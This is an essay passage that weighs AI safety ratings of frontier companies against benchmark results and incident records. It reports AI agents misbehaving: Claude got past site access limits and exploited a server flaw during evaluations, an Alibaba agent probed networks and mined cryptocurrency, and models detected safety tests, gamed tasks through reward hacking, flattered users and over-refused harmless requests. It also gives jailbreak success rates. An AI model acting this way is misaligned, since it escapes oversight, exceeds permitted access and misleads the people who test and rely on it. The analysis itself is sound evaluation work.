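A company's disclosure score also depends on its willingness to write a report for the scorers. The Stanford team asks each company to address every criterion in a report, which can include previously unpublished information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that 30% of companies agreed to write one, down from 74% in 2024.

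Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not submit reports in 2025. The Stanford team compiled reports for them from public sources and sent them the initial scores, which Anthropic then discussed with the team at length. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those that didn't.

Some of this gap probably reflects real differences in openness. Wan and colleagues identified six criteria that a company can meet only with something already public, such as a log of changes to its model. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these criteria, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the overall one, so Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developers might have scored higher with their own reports.

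Wan and colleagues disclose two ties to companies they scored. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. The team also used a search agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 to look for information about the six companies without their own reports, including Anthropic.

The team compared the agent's findings with those of the human researchers. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 criteria per company and missed information on 8. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and the team often needed expert knowledge to tell the difference, so people reviewed everything it found.

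The third scorecard, from *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), uses language models to do the scoring. The system searches the web for documentation on a model. Three language models then judge whether the documentation on each subject is detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority decides. Severe risks and safety tests make up 45% of the total score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

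Mamirov and colleagues report that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reach 80%, and a chart caption adds Meta to that group. This puts xAI near the top, whereas the Stanford index has it in joint last place. The public dashboard of the *AI Transparency Atlas* gives section scores for individual models. Combining them with the published weights produces these totals, shown beside the Stanford score where both scored the same model:

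| Model | Company | Atlas | Stanford index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 93.5 | – |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 87 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 86 | – |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 77.5 | 31 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 75.5 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 68 | 41 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 61 | – |

Anthropic's 80% can't go into this list because it comes from the paper, and the dashboard uses a different scoring rule. On the dashboard, a subject earns full points if the documentation covers it at all, so detailed and superficial coverage score the same.

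The two scorecards differ most on Grok 3. The Atlas gives it 100% for documentation of severe risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. On the Stanford index, it gets none of the five points for disclosure about risks. One of those points is for listing the risks the company considered, and nine of the 13 companies earned it.

Timing might explain part of this. The Stanford team gathered its information on Grok 3 in mid-2025, while Mamirov and colleagues were still consulting documents in December. By then, xAI had published a system card for Grok 4.1 that covers refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses, so a search for Grok 3 could have picked up material on a later model.

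The Atlas may well be wrong, too. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, and the Stanford team's experience suggests that automated searches need one. The Mamirov paper also refers to 23 subsections, but its table lists 36. I trust the Stanford score for Grok 3 more than the Atlas score, and I wouldn't use the Atlas to decide whether xAI is transparent.

### Why careful companies might disclose more

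The 17 Stanford criteria and the White House study both fit well with the explanation that the raters reward companies for publishing a lot about risks. The disclosure scorecards rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the companies that publish the most on every subject get the best safety ratings. Meta's 2024 results and the scores on data and computing power don't fit that version.

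But they would also fit if the raters were right about which companies are careful. A company can't honestly publish the results of a test it never ran. Only four of the 13 companies on the Stanford index tested their model's risks before release and published the results with it: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Disclosure on this criterion is therefore some evidence of practice. A published policy is weaker evidence, because a company can write one without changing what it does.

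Companies can also stay silent for reasons other than carelessness. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks can expose a company to lawsuits. ARI scored the documentation of seven models and found OpenAI's o1-preview and xAI's Grok-2 well behind the models from Google and Meta. One explanation it offers is that startups that rely on selling model access have more to lose from openness than large companies with other income. Disclosure scores could therefore rank a careful startup below a large company that takes less care.

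IBM would make a good test case because it has 16 of the Stanford index's 17 points for disclosure about risks, safeguards and monitoring, and none of the three safety raters covers it. If the raters mainly reward that kind of disclosure, FLI's reviewers should place IBM near the top. A low grade would mean that they look for something the index doesn't measure, and their written comments could show what it is.

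## Checking the order against tests of models and records of harm

Scorecards based on what companies disclose can't separate a careful company from one that merely writes well about risk. Tests that outsiders run on released models are the best available check. The testers send the same requests to every company's model and score the replies, so a company can raise its score only by changing the model or the filters around it.

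The raters also grade things these tests don't measure, such as who can overrule a chief executive and how well a company protects its model weights. The tests also miss models that the public can't use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that its own staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely before outside testers finished their work on it. The benchmark results in FLI's July 2026 edition are for Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic had by then built a more capable model, Mythos, and restricted access to it.

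A good score can also mislead. Companies can train their models on public tests, and some models have learned to distinguish safety tests from real use, according to Fattahi (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes an assessment backed by more than 30 countries. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a customer.

### FLI's Current Harms grades

Current Harms is the FLI domain that relies most on outside tests.

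| Company | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | B | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D+ | F | F |
| Z.ai | D | D | C- |
| DeepSeek | D | D+ | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D+ | C- |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

The leading three hold the top places in every edition, but OpenAI came first in July 2025. In July 2026 Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished well above Meta, although FLI ranked Meta above both overall.

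Benchmarks account for four of the nine criteria in the July 2026 edition:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of whether a model resists attacks, refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and avoids social bias.
- AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, has 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies, and counts how many the model refuses.
- TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.
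- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) dashboard averages six tests, including attacks on AI agents, hazardous virology questions and pressure to lie.

The other five criteria are protection against users training away the safeguards, watermarking, privacy, incidents and military use. Anthropic does not lead on all of these. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) noted that Anthropic was the only one of the seven companies that didn't train on users' chats by default. Anthropic changed that policy the following month, and all nine companies now train on ordinary users' chats by default. FLI found no watermark in Claude's text, while Google DeepMind marks both text and images. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their best models with nothing to stop users from removing the safeguards.

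Reviewers decide how to weigh this evidence, so a grade can depart from the test results. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, OpenAI beat Google DeepMind on three of the four benchmarks but got the lower grade. The panel advised OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users, and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". That concern probably lowered its grade, even though the domain had no criterion on incidents yet. Google DeepMind got similar advice about psychological harm, so its watermarking may also have contributed to its higher grade.

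The benchmarks did not affect Meta's D- in July 2026, because none of them had results for its new model, Muse Spark. One reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety and a $375 million verdict in New Mexico, where a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The finding is serious, but most of it isn't about how Meta handles frontier AI, and Meta had asked the court to keep chatbots out of the trial.

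### What the benchmarks show

FLI collected these scores in May for its July 2026 grading sheets. Higher is better on the first three benchmarks, and lower is better on the CAIS dashboard.

| Company | Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
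| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI never rank below a tie for third on the four benchmarks, and Mistral is last on all of them. The rank correlation with FLI's overall order of these eight companies is 0.66 for HELM Safety, 0.59 for AIR-Bench, 0.74 for TrustLLM and 0.79 for the CAIS dashboard. FLI's reviewers had seen these scores, but that can't explain much of the agreement, because the four benchmarks would make up about 7% of the overall grade if every criterion in the domain counted equally.

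Almost all of the match comes from the two ends of the list. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, the correlations among the remaining five companies fall to between 0.05 and 0.36. The tests therefore give little support to the middle of FLI's order, where FLI places Google DeepMind well above the others.

Two of Google DeepMind's scores also need correcting. Its average of 0.87 on HELM Safety leaves out the social bias test, on which it scored 0.00, though the other companies' averages include that test. With the zero, its average would be 0.70. The test accepts only exactly matching answers, and the previous Gemini model scored 0.96 on it, so the zero probably reflects badly formatted answers more than bias. DeepSeek and Mistral also scored oddly low on the test, so it is fairest to drop it for every company. Google DeepMind then ranks sixth of the eight, behind xAI and DeepSeek.

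The error on AIR-Bench seems to be in the opposite direction. Gemini's overall score of 0.77 is lower than all four of its category scores, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average can't be lower than every score it averages, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If the category scores are right, Google DeepMind is fifth on that benchmark, ahead of xAI.

Three companies' AIR-Bench scores rose between the December and July editions while their overall FLI scores fell: xAI (0.40 to 0.77), DeepSeek (0.48 to 0.78) and Z.ai (0.55 to 0.94). Z.ai's score rose partly because its earlier result was for a smaller model. Still, the gains suggest that a company can teach a model to refuse harmful requests fairly quickly, without improving its governance or publishing a framework.

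A model can also do well on AIR-Bench by refusing too much. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the top score there but gets only 0.46 on the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, compared with 0.94 for both Claude and GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones.

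The July 2025 results allow a cleaner check because they include Meta and date from the month when all three raters published scores. The AIR-Bench scores were 0.85 for OpenAI, 0.82 for Anthropic, 0.74 for Google DeepMind, 0.69 for Meta and 0.51 for xAI. The rank correlation is 0.80 with both FLI and SaferAI and 0.70 with AI Lab Watch, about as high as the raters' agreement with one another. SaferAI read only safety frameworks and the testers read none, so a shared misreading of company documents can't explain why the SaferAI and AIR-Bench orders are alike. Five companies are too few to prove much, but this is better evidence than another document-based rating would be.

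FLI's sheets that month included two more tests, which it later dropped. In a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute, attackers succeeded in 1.45% of chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.46% with OpenAI's o3, 4.14% with Grok 3 and 5.90% with Meta's Llama 4. In a test by Cisco, automated attacks worked on 36% of harmful prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 96% for Llama 3.1 and 100% for DeepSeek R1. Cisco tested two OpenAI models, and the attacks worked on 26% of prompts for o1-preview and 86% for GPT-4o. OpenAI would have ranked first of the five companies on o1-preview's result and third on GPT-4o's, so one test of one model is an unreliable basis for ranking a company.

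### Misaligned behavior and other outside tests

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) dashboard includes some tests of whether models behave honestly when nobody has asked for anything dangerous, which is different from refusing a dangerous request. The center's AI Safety Newsletter called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model at the time because it had the lowest score on the dashboard's risk index. Anthropic was still first in May 2026, but not on every test.

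One of the six, MASK, measures whether a model lies under pressure. Anthropic's score worsened from 3.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 17.1 with Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's improved from 20.7 to 9.9. Z.ai (15.8) also overtook Anthropic. Google DeepMind, at 53.8, did worse than every company except Mistral.

xAI's third place on the dashboard is more surprising, since FLI gave the company an F in the same domain. Most of its lead over Google DeepMind comes from the virology test, where Grok scores 43.9 and Gemini 99.5, which means that Gemini answered nearly every hazardous question. Without that test, the gap between the two companies shrinks from 10.6 points to 1.6. Grok does much worse than Gemini against attacks on AI agents, 90.1 to 68.0. Someone who worries most about bioweapons would rank these two companies differently from someone who worries about hijacked agents.

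Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has some of the newest results. The company writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

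Models with public weights seem to do worst in tests of how models behave as autonomous agents, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026). This result counts against DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which release the weights of their best models.

Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that researches and advises on AI safety, tests Western and Chinese models side by side. Its first report covered 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families scored above 80 points on every test of safeguards, while a fifth of models scored below 60. Only four models scored above 80 on honesty. In May 2026, Concordia AI's news page, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

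Concordia AI also has a financial tie to DeepSeek, one of the companies it monitors, because DeepSeek paid it to produce the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These are good terms, and the assessment is a change in DeepSeek's practice, since a few months earlier FLI had found no public mention of the company using outside testing before release. But the payment is relevant when comparing DeepSeek with its rivals on Concordia AI's platform.

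*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compared four models and found that the Claude and GPT models resisted attempts at misuse, while the Gemini and Grok models did not.

*The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), an intelligibberish blog post and a weaker source, describes a similar split on another benchmark. Attacks on Claude models almost never worked, but more than 30% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The post also reports that Claude models often failed tests of autonomous behavior and flattered users almost every time, so resistance to attacks evidently doesn't guarantee good behavior in other situations.

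### Incidents and who reports them

The public record of harm depends on who looks for failures and reports them, so it isn't necessarily a better measure than a benchmark. If a careful company has 10 failures and reports 8, while a careless one has 40 and reports 2, a count of published reports would make the careful company look four times as bad. Disclosure scorecards have the opposite bias, because publishing more can only help a company's score.

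Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

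Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the report, since few outsiders would otherwise have known about most of this. But the report also shows a failure in Anthropic's practices, because it gave its models access to the live internet without reliable limits on what they could do there.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Those reasons are reasonable, but without the names, outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of the incidents' severity.

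xAI's most serious incident came to light in a different way. In January 2026 users of X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. According to the press reports that the Future of Life Institute collected, researchers found that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI at first blamed the users. It later announced that it had blocked such edits on X, but investigators found that the separate Grok app would still make the images. Grok's public posts made the harm easier to count than harm in private chats, but that doesn't excuse the scale of it or the slow response.

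Before an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, 12 OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's chats as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack but didn't alert the police, and the attacker opened a second account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized, and the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police. The company's monitoring had worked. The failure was in how managers responded to the warning, which a benchmark wouldn't have detected.

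The record is thinner for companies with fewer users or less press coverage. Mistral's only entry in FLI's list is the theft of its source code. Alibaba's entry, like Anthropic's, comes from its own researchers, who reported that an AI agent in training had started probing internal networks and mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall had caught the activity. FLI's reviewers praised Alibaba's response, so reporting a failure doesn't always hurt a company's grade.

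A company may not know about some of the harm its models contribute to. Press reports have linked Claude to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, through a military targeting system. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied a role, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the model. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, sees a contradiction in ranking such a company first. Amodei replied that even this use wouldn't cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. Both facts matter when judging the company, but nobody can yet say whether Claude contributed to the deaths.

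Incident counts are therefore no use for ranking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are more informative about xAI, because outsiders found its failure, which was very large and which the company only partly fixed.

### Which parts of the order hold up

The table compares four common features of the ratings with this evidence. The benchmark rows use the July 2026 edition, except in the last column, which uses the December 2025 edition because Meta has no later results.

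| Evidence | Anthropic first | Google DeepMind in the top three | xAI low | Chinese developers below Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Harms, Jul 2025 | No, second to OpenAI | Yes | Level with Meta | Yes |
| Current Harms, Dec 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, last | Only Z.ai |
| Current Harms, Jul 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, last with Mistral | No |
| HELM Safety | No, third | No | No, level with Google DeepMind | Yes, but only DeepSeek tested |
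| AIR-Bench | No, tied for third | No | Yes | DeepSeek and Z.ai, not Alibaba |
| TrustLLM | Yes | No | Level with Google DeepMind and DeepSeek | No |
| CAIS dashboard | Yes | No, sixth | No, third | Alibaba, and Z.ai by 0.2 points |
| Concordia AI, 2025 | Tied with OpenAI at best | No | – | – |
| Incident records | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

Google DeepMind's place in the order has the least support from the tests. Its Current Harms grades keep it in the top three, but no benchmark in the July 2026 edition puts it there. In July 2025 it was third on AIR-Bench among the five companies that all three raters cover. Its score has barely moved since, while Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI have caught up with it or passed it. The raters also give it credit for safety research, watermarking and a detailed framework. Those are real achievements, but they haven't made Gemini as hard to misuse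 as Claude or GPT.
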